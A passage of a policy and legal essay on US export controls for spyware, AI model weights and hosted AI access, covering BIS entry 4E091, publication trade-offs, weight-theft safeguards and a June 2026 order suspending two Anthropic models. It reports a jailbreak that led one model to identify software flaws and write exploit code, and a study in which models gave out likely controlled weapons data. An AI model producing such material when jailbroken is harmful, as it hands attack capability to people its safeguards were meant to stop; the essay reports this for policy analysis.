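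In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They also replaced the broad reference to operating and communicating with intrusion software with the narrower phrase "command and control", and excluded tools that only install authorised updates. In October 2021 BIS published its own version, which security researchers could accept. It took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule let companies export to most destinations without a licence but kept restrictions on government buyers in many countries, and on many private buyers in places such as China and Russia.

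European Union countries had applied the original entries since the end of 2014, but there is little sign that spyware sales fell. Vendors and their customers keep contracts secret, so no public figures allow a proper comparison before and after. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counted at least 74 governments that had bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023. The total might have been higher without the controls, but it is hard to reconcile with a shrinking market.

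Part of the explanation is that a licence requirement only gives a government the power to refuse, and the officials issuing these licences did not always share the human-rights aims that had prompted the controls. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it the following year, after leaked company files showed that its customers included Sudan and Ethiopia. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar but uses its lists. Its defence ministry approved exports by NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware became the industry's best-known product.

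Governments had more effect when they acted against individual companies. German prosecutors investigated FinFisher for exporting without a licence, and the business became insolvent in 2022. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on the Entity List. Moody's soon warned that NSO might default, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries that could buy its companies' cyber tools from 102 to 37. Concentration among suppliers also helped, because 56 of the 74 governments in the Carnegie count had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it. But NSO survived, and an American investment group bought control of it in 2025. Engineers who leave a spyware company can also start another with little more than their expertise and some computers, so this chokepoint is much weaker than the one in lithography machines.

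## Controls on trained weights, and the exemption for published ones

Like encryption software, model weights are files that anyone can copy, which makes them hard to control. The United States controlled them anyway in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad, unless the developer had published them. BIS never enforced the entry and has since deleted it, but it still merits close reading because it shows how BIS decided which models warranted control and how to treat those that anybody could download.

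### What entry 4E091 covered

The entry applied to models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. Developers had to count the operations in both the original training and any later fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and cleaning data. For a simple model with *N* weights, each piece of training data takes about 2*N* operations to process and another 4*N* to adjust the weights. With *D* pieces of data,

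operations = 6 × *N* × *D*.

A model with a trillion weights would therefore reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read.

BIS anticipated that developers might train a small model on a large one's outputs. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data toward the model's training total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations spent training it. A small model trained on a controlled model's outputs could therefore be controlled too.

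Published weights were exempt, whatever their size. BIS also exempted closed models that were no better than the best published one, and published models that somebody had fine-tuned privately, up to a limit. Both exemptions depended on a number that can be called *P*: the operations needed, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best published model. The entry then worked like this:

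control threshold = max(10<sup>26</sup>, *P*)

permitted private fine-tuning = max(2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, *P* ÷ 4)

The rule's introduction gives 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> instead of 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, apparently by mistake. The table shows what would have happened if *P* had been 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and a developer had wanted to send weights to a company in India.

| Model | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
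| Closed, 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No, because that is less than *P* |
| Closed, 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Yes |
| Published, any number of operations | No |
| Best published model, with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of private fine-tuning | No |
| Best published model, with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of private fine-tuning | Yes |
| Closed, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of them on answers from a closed model that took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |

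India was outside a group of 18 allies that included Britain, Japan and Germany. Companies based in those countries could usually receive weights without a licence, while BIS would by default refuse applications to send them to anyone else. The entry also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on chips subject to American controls. Access to a hosted model through an API faced no new restrictions in any country.

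Anyone, including a Chinese company, could raise *P* by publishing a model trained with more than *P* operations, and the American control would automatically cover fewer models. BIS specified that *P* would not fall as algorithms improved, so that exporters could rely on it. But because *P* counted training operations rather than measuring ability, a developer with efficient secret methods could have used fewer than *P* operations to train a closed model better than any published one, and exported it freely.

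### Why BIS left published weights alone

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the exemption mostly by the state of the industry in January 2025. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, because the open models' developers had used less computing power and lacked some of the leading companies' unpublished techniques. Models below the threshold were already on servers around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved nothing.

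BIS also saw benefits in publishing weights. Small research groups could study the safety of open models, and small companies could build products that the leading developers had neglected, such as specialised translation software. Governments could test open models for dangers themselves. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and promised to keep watching.

The exemption for weaker closed models followed from the exemption for open ones, because nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. For closed models above the threshold, BIS worried that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of all the model's capabilities, and that further copying would be almost impossible to stop.

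These reasons are consistent with each other, but they depend on facts that can change. If open models catch up with closed ones, the exemption covers models as dangerous as those the entry was written to control, and as *P* rises, the closed models stop being controlled too. The entry could delay the spread of a capability only until somebody published a model that had it.

### From non-enforcement to removal

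On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and announced that it had told its enforcement staff to ignore all of it, including the control on weights. At the same time, BIS added to its controls on computing. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice on preventing diversion of chips, and guidance on the use of advanced Chinese chips.

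Formally removing the rule took another eighteen months. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a rule expected to rescind parts of the original to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, then withdrew it in mid-March. In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the original rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress. During that period, the regulations still required exporters of advanced weights to get a licence, but officials had promised not to apply the requirement.

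BIS finally deleted 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept some other parts of the 2025 rule, including the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips. When BIS announced the new rule, it said the rule would bring remote computing into line with the limits on shipping chips and did not mention weights.

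The control list no longer has an entry for unpublished weights, but they are still subject to the general regulations. An American company cannot send them to an embargoed country or knowingly supply them for a weapons programme, and BIS can restrict a particular company by letter.

### Does publication defeat the chip controls?

*The Open Weight Paradox* compares the American policy to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". The argument is that weights contain the benefit of the restricted computing, publication gives them to everyone, and the exemption therefore defeats the chip controls. Each of these claims is partly true.

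Having a model's weights saves the computing and time needed to train it. At the new limit for rented computing, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than ten years. Downloading 2.8 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per weight, takes about six hours on a one-gigabit connection. But the saving shrinks each year as better algorithms reduce the computing that training requires. A rival that obtains the weights also doesn't get the training data, the experience of running a huge cluster, or the chips to train a successor.

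Anyone can download published weights, but not everyone can run them. Kimi K3 needs dozens of advanced chips, which rules out most individuals and many small organisations unless they rent the hardware. Smaller models are much easier to run. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 in two versions, one that runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor and one that needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Almost anyone can use a model as small as the second, though it is less capable.

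Whether publication defeats the chip controls therefore depends on their aim. They cannot keep a published model's abilities from a group that needs only one copy, but they can still limit how widely a rival uses AI, because running free weights still takes hardware. At the earlier invented figure of 40 chips for every 500 simultaneous users, serving ten million users at once would take 800,000 chips. That is nearly as many as CNAS thought China could acquire under the January 2026 rule, and almost twice what it expected Chinese factories to make in a year. The comparison is rough because the chips are not identical.

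If the aim is to keep a lead in developing AI, whether the exemption for published weights undermines the controls depends on how far open models trail closed ones. A rival that can download only last year's model is still behind, but it can use that model to help build its next one, by writing code, checking experiments and producing training data. The smaller the lag, the more this helps. BIS relied on a clear lag in January 2025, but by the summer of 2026 it was much harder to rely on one.

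So the factory comparison overstates the problem. Anyone can copy published weights, but running them takes computing power, which is scarce.

### Kimi K3 and foreign availability

American publication helps a rival only if the American model is better than what the rival can already download from elsewhere. In symbols,

gain from American publication = max(0, best American open model − best other open model).

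Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 sharply reduced this gain, at least for general-purpose work, because the model scored nearly as well as the latest American ones. An American licence requirement for open weights would not have kept Kimi K3 from anyone in China, where its developer is based. Kimi K3 would also have raised *P* under 4E091. If a model that good took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train with published methods, BIS would have had to let American companies export closed models trained with up to that many operations without a licence.

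This is the strongest practical argument for the exemption, but two models with the same average benchmark score can differ greatly in a specific dangerous ability. A foreign model may be as good as an American one at finding flaws in software, for example, but much worse at carrying out an attack on its own. Publishing the American model would then still give attackers a new capability. A test of foreign availability would have to compare specific dangerous abilities, whereas 4E091 relied on an aggregate of common benchmarks.

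The foreign supply of open models also depends partly on American controls. A White House official alleged that Moonshot used banned chips, and others claimed that it distilled American models. If either is true, gaps in the controls on chips or hosted models helped produce the open model that now makes a control on weights look pointless. Tighter chip controls could therefore slow the release of foreign weights, even though they don't apply to the files themselves, but they wouldn't affect the models that Chinese companies have already published.

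Some American politicians have tried to restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced that June, would keep most Chinese AI out of federal agencies. Supporters of such measures worry about hidden faults, political censorship and dependence on a rival's technology. These are reasonable concerns for a government department, but an import ban does not limit what China can do with its own models. It would also deprive American researchers and security companies of tools that attackers could still download. Running the weights on American servers already addresses the common worry that users' data will go to China.

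The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish weights, partly so that businesses and universities around the world would build on American models instead of Chinese ones. A licence requirement for weights would conflict with that aim unless it covered only models much more capable than any already public.

China could stop publication too. Its government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In August 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including software that recommends content by analysing users' data, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the video app TikTok. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with Chinese rules, including those on technology exports. Neither step restricted open weights, but both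 show that Beijing thinks it has the right to block exports of AI software.

Chinese officials would have to weigh secrecy against the benefits of openness. Free models win Chinese companies users abroad, who run the models on their own hardware. The companies could not easily serve these users with their own limited supply of chips. If Beijing ended these releases, the best foreign open model would gradually fall behind, and publishing American models would again give rivals something they could not get elsewhere. The case for the American exemption therefore depends partly on whether Beijing lets the releases continue.

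### Who gets delayed when a developer withholds a model

Keeping weights private delays some people more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this mathematically for three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign intelligence agencies, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or find a foreign substitute. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, may also find a substitute, but they have less money and skill to find one. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait for a model that is easy to download.

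The model assumes that adversaries and defenders each have a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute, with rate *λ* per year, so that the average wait is 1 ÷ *λ* years. In the main example the rate is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Future years count for less than the present, at a discount rate *ρ*. The discounted time that a group spends with the capability, if the developer withholds the model, is

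*A* = *λ* ÷ [*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)].

With *ρ* at 0.35, this comes to 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Withholding the model thus gives adversaries an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, as Commey admits, but many people who argue for secrecy overlook it.

Publication gives each group the most help where it would otherwise have gone without. If the model is worth *q* to a group, publication raises its expected capability after *t* years by

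*q* × *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>.

With equal usefulness and the same rates, publication adds 0.39*q* for sophisticated adversaries after one year and 0.50*q* for defenders. But opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full *q*, because they have almost no other way of getting the capability. Under this formula, the case for publication holds against a foreign intelligence agency, but the main harm is that publication helps people who could not have obtained the capability themselves.

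Commey then compares four policies: offering only hosted access, giving selected defenders the model before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with few restrictions. An early copy for defenders helps only if they use it to fix their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate *μ* and the private period lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

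*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*μ*+*λ*)*τ*</sup>),

where *λ* is the adversaries' rate. With *μ* at 2.5 and *λ* at 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. With slow defenders (*μ* = 0.5) and fast adversaries (*λ* = 4), it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and extending it forever would hardly help.

In the main example, giving defenders an early copy ranks slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards, and both rank above permanent hosted access. Publication with few restrictions ranks last. Safeguards help because they deter some casual attackers, even though experts can remove them. Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards ranked first in 43.6 per cent of them, the early copy in 31.3 per cent, hosted access in 18.3 per cent and publication with few restrictions in 6.8 per cent.

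These percentages come from illustrative inputs and depend heavily on the ranges chosen for them, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Hosted access won in 7.7 per cent of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones. It did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated adversaries were slow to find substitutes, which is roughly the situation BIS described for models above its threshold.

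The model leaves out several things that matter for export controls. It treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, and it does not represent a race in which one published AI model helps a rival train the next. It represents chips only as a delay between getting the weights and using them. Most importantly, it assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but a release like Kimi K3 gives both groups a substitute on the same day. Any remaining advantage then goes to whoever has the chips and staff to use it first.

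Commey separately considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding another one would not limit that state but might disadvantage defenders, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough misuse by others. If the state's equivalent is publicly downloadable, those others can get it too, and withholding achieves even less. The argument does not apply to a model clearly better than every published one, because such a model has no public substitute.

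### Theft of unpublished weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can remove the safeguards and run the model without the developer watching. The developer cannot later cut off the thief's access, as it could by closing a customer's account. Unlike publication, theft may benefit only one rival, since a government that has secretly obtained a leading model has good reason not to share it.

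Thieves don't apply for licences, so a licence requirement can guard against theft only indirectly, by limiting how many places hold a copy of the weights and setting conditions for guarding them. The 2025 rule did this for many weights stored abroad, and AGORA's archived copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets out the conditions. A data centre had to meet the American government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. It also had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet people before letting them in unescorted, and have either guards on patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.

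To address slow leaks through the network, one condition required operators to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that led to the weights. If somebody could extract the weights within six months at that rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. Extracting a 2.8-terabyte model in six months takes about 180 kilobytes a second. A service that sends each user 100 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes per token, reaches that rate with about 440 simultaneous users. Nearly every popular hosted model would therefore have needed the restricted API, though the rule allowed normal use of it.

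These conditions applied only to exports, so a developer that kept its weights on servers in California did not have to meet them, even though its copy was the original and probably the one most worth stealing. The rule also exempted employees of American and allied companies from the deemed-export requirement, so a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could work with controlled weights without a licence. This helped laboratories that recruit worldwide, but left companies mostly responsible for guarding against insiders. Since November 2026, BIS has had no list-based control on weights, so it imposes such conditions only through licences for chips.

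### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. The 2025 rule mostly avoided conflict with that limit because it controlled only weights that developers had chosen to keep private. It stated that none of its data-centre guidelines should prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A rule that required a licence before anyone could post weights online would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment, and *The Open Weight Paradox* treats the constitutional protection of code as a real barrier to such a rule.

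The case for protecting weights as speech begins with the encryption rulings of the 1990s, which treated source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers can make a similar argument about weights, which they examine to learn how a model represents facts or why it makes mistakes. The Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and distributing information counts as speech, and weights are at least information. Requiring a licence to publish them would also be a prior restraint, like the encryption rules that Bernstein challenged.

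However, people don't write or read weights the way programmers write and read source code. A training program produces them, and almost everyone who downloads them wants to run them. The judges who ruled for Daniel Bernstein expressly left open whether their ruling covered machine-readable code, which weights resemble more than his source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The government could defend a control on weights in the same way.

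The outcome might depend more on what the government could prove than on whether weights are speech. Under the test in Peter Junger's case, the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would directly reduce it. That would be difficult for an American model no better than China's Kimi K3, since foreigners could download Kimi K3 instead. It would be easier for a model that was well ahead of every published one and had demonstrated a specific dangerous ability, particularly if officials had to decide quickly and the developer could appeal to a court.

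## Whether access to a hosted model is an export

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still sell hosted access to it around the world. American officials had long classed remote use of software as a service that needed no export licence. For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department treated remote use of two Anthropic models as needing one.

### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the two share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped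 test Fable and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

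At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", or face criminal and civil penalties. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

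Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he gave no evidence for it in the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model.

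Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it exposed minor. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, suspending Fable did not keep this particular ability from Chinese intelligence. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and its comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had found, which may be less than a patient attacker could get.

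S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested Fable's original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

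*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a second letter, in which Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June. He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, while Fable remained unavailable. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense because a short list of organisations is much easier to check than the general public.

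On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable became available again the next day. Anthropic still had no way to tell American users from foreign ones, but by then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. With the filter, harmless programming requests were refused more often than before.

### Does a reply release the model?

Lutnick's order depended on an argument with three premises:

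1. The model is technology that the Commerce Department may control.
2. Replying to a user's prompt releases that technology to the user.
3. Releasing it to a foreign national is an export, even inside the United States.

Whether the model is controlled technology depends partly on what "model" means. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export-control law best, since they are the technology itself, and BIS had classified them that way in 2025. But Lutnick named the models and did not mention weights. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time the department had treated a whole AI model as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier.

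An "is informed" letter still needs a legal ground, and Lutnick cited two. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this ground some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using it against every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that Commerce has usually sent such letters about dealings with particular companies.

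Lutnick also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Lutnick had followed the statute's procedures for interagency review and public notice. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

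Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the published exclusion, since so many people use Fable. This defence seems weak, because Fable's customers never receive a copy they could pass on.

The premise about foreign nationals has the firmest support. The deemed-export rule has covered releases inside the United States for decades, and according to Harvard Law Review, Congress has in effect accepted it. But officials have been reluctant to apply it to new technologies. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, says his colleagues exempted most emerging technology from the rule because of its effect on American businesses. He also objects to the inconsistency of barring Canadians from using the models while, by his account, loopholes let the chips behind them go to China.

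The argument is weakest on whether a reply releases the model. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counted a foreigner's visual inspection of American equipment as a release, without requiring that the visitor learn anything from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2016) changed the definition so that an inspection counts only if it reveals technology or source code. It explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not a release. A Fable user sees no weights, source code or description of the model's structure. BIS also requires permission to release technology by giving somebody a password or key, but an API key only lets a customer send requests to the model, without access to its weights.

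Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distilling it. Harvard Law Review answers with the rule on object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction does not amount to a release, the possibility of distillation should not either. A distilled model also has its own weights, so the distiller has copied the original model's behaviour without seeing the technology that produced it. However, the analogy only works for users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. For a user in Toronto, the better argument is that Anthropic has not sent a program.

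BIS's older advisory opinions on cloud computing support that argument, and companies have relied on them for years. But Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* cautions that BIS wrote each opinion for a particular set of facts, and none of them concerned a program that can write new programs. The House bill on remote access raises the same doubt about BIS's authority over hosted models as it does about its authority over rented chips.

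Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", though he is more doubtful about access than about weights. He thinks the government could defend a ban on all access as a precaution if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers. That defense would depend on how well the filters work, which is disputed. Access by people who only wanted help with ordinary tasks, such as a spreadsheet, would still not meet the definition of release.

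Other laws cover services more directly, but none supports an order this broad. The Treasury uses its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services for Russia, although the statute behind those powers protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The export regulations themselves restrict the support, including services, that Americans may knowingly give to foreign military intelligence in certain countries. That rule could have stopped Anthropic from serving a Chinese intelligence agency without anyone having to decide what counts as a release, but it would not have applied to Canadians.

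The November 2026 rule on rented chips avoids this difficulty by licensing the shipment of the chips. A model on a server in California never leaves the country, so there is no shipment to license.

No court has resolved the dispute in this case. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, lost access to Fable and sued in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that no statute gave Commerce this power, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. A third argument, based on the protection for informational materials, would matter mainly if the government fell back on its sanctions powers. Legion dropped *Legion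 LegalTech v. United States* after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

The order still took effect within hours. A company facing criminal penalties has little reason to keep a product running while it disputes definitions. Kessler reminded developers in July that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate before releasing new models.

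### When the answer itself is controlled

A government could let people use a model and require a licence only for particular information in its answers, rather than block access altogether. In Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue that American law already does this, although few people have noticed.

They start from the definitions. The State Department's arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), control "technical data", which is information needed to design, make or operate weapons and other items on the Munitions List. The Commerce Department's rules control technology for dual-use items in a similar way. Both definitions depend on what the information is for, and neither mentions who or what produced it. If a model gives a user in Shanghai a working design for a missile guidance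 system, the legal result should be the same as if an American engineer had emailed it. This also settles whether there was a release, because the user receives the answer.

The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel did this work, tested whether current models could produce such information. Its researchers questioned publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons, with help from an expert who had classified items for the State Department. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The researchers asked plainly and tried no jailbreaks, so a determined user could probably have obtained more.

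The result shows that controlled answers are possible, but not how common or how useful they are. Nobody built anything from the answers to see whether they were correct. The researchers and their expert judged the answers to be controlled, without a ruling by the State Department. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone evade the rules, which is sensible but prevents others from repeating the test.

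Legal responsibility for such an export falls on the exporter, which the Commerce Department's rules define as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. The foreign user is the recipient, so Khawam and Schnabel conclude that the exporter is normally the company that built the model and offers access to it. A jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company, because civil penalties for export violations do not require intent. Khawam and Schnabel limit their conclusion about who the exporter is to cases in which one company both develops and runs the model. If a software firm builds a product on another company's API and chooses its own customers, the firm arguably has more control than that company over where the answers go.

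Complying would be very hard for the provider. Deciding whether a technical document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the decision depends on the user's nationality and location, which the user can misstate. A provider could refuse all questions about aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing, but that would make its product useless to many legitimate engineers. Khawam and Schnabel recommend strict duties for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere, and want officials to consider whether foreign models give the same answers.

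Rozenshtein thinks this approach might also cover cyberattacks, since BIS controls some hacking tools and an answer could contain the technology for developing or using them. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's order was not that specific. He named two models but did not identify any kind of answer or any controlled item that answers would help to build. The hacking-tool rules also exempt technology that people exchange to report software flaws, so they would not cover some of the work that defenders want from a model like Fable.

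### Hard cases

The two kinds of control can give different results for the same user. The table assumes that BIS's older opinions on cloud services are correct and that the controlled answer contains technology as the Commerce Department's rules define it.

| User of an American hosted model | Access under the June letter | Access under ordinary rules | A controlled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian in Toronto | Licence | No licence | Export to Canada, often without a licence |
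| Indian student in California | Licence | No licence | Deemed export to India |
| Indian citizen with US permanent residence | No licence | No licence | No export |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence | No licence | Export to Singapore |
| Delaware subsidiary of the same company | Licence only for its foreign staff | No licence | No export until a foreign employee or the parent company receives it |

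Suppose the Indian student shares a terminal with an American classmate. If the American asks for help with a controlled radar component, no export occurs, but if he then shows her the answer, he may have made an export. If she asks the same question, the exporter is probably the provider, which cannot see who is typing. Giving her controlled source code would be a deemed export, but giving her a compiled program that did the same job would not. She could run the compiled program immediately, though she would learn less from it than from the source code.

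The June letter applied to the Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore because the definition of a foreign person covers companies incorporated outside the United States. It would have applied equally to a Singaporean company with no Chinese connection. A subsidiary incorporated in Delaware was not a foreign person, whoever owned it. The November rule on rented chips is instead based on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, so it treats both subsidiaries as Chinese. Under present law, the Singapore subsidiary may therefore be unable to rent a large number of advanced chips from a Malaysian data centre unless the operator has a licence, but it can use an American hosted model without one if no military use is involved.

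An answer assembled from public facts is harder to classify. Suppose a model takes the dimensions of a radar part from one published paper, the material from another and the operating frequency from a third, then calculates a manufacturing tolerance that nobody has published. The Commerce Department's rules don't cover the three published facts, but they may cover the tolerance if a manufacturer needs it to reach the controlled level of performance. Khawam and Schnabel add that a reply to one person is not a publication, even if anyone can use the model. Some of the source material might not be exempt under ITAR either, because ITAR provides fewer ways to put information in the public domain.

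A human engineer who did the same calculation and sent it abroad would face the same rule, so the law is consistent here. But the engineer would probably know which part of the work was new, while a model may not be able to distinguish a fact it has repeated from one it has derived. Its provider would have to search the published literature to find out.

### What providers restrict, and how they could check

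American providers already refuse many foreign customers, though no licence requirement obliges them to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish lists of countries where they offer their models, and mainland China is not on them. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from places outside its list. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said at the time that its service for eligible customers in China had not changed. A customer refused by a model's developer may therefore still be able to buy access from a reseller.

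Country lists did not stop Chinese companies from buying through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve. The ban now covers a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, which export law does not cover. But this is a commercial policy that Anthropic can change at any time and other providers need not adopt. An owner could also evade the threshold by holding 49 per cent openly and the rest through associates.

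Providers can check identity in several ways. A network address and a payment card suggest where somebody is, but not their nationality. Both are easy to check, and easy to fake with a VPN or a borrowed card. A passport and a live photograph can establish nationality, but many Americans have no passport, and a permanent resident with an Indian passport also needs to show a residence card. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked some API customers for a government identity document before letting them use certain models. It accepts documents from many countries, so the check establishes only that a responsible person exists, which is much less than the June letter would have required.

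Even an accurate nationality check is slow at large scale. If a provider checked 200 million users and the software wrongly rejected 1 per cent of them, two million people would need an appeal. At five minutes per appeal, a thousand reviewers working eight hours a day would take about 21 working days to hear them all. A person who passes the check can also still lend the account to somebody else.

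Business customers create a further problem because the provider often sees only the company that pays. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls on AI use based on users' nationality. The firm's article on Mondaq explains that these controls might have to cover API calls, internal tools with a built-in model, and agents that send requests automatically. If a foreign client emails an American company and the company's software passes the message to a model, the client may have used the model without either of them knowing.

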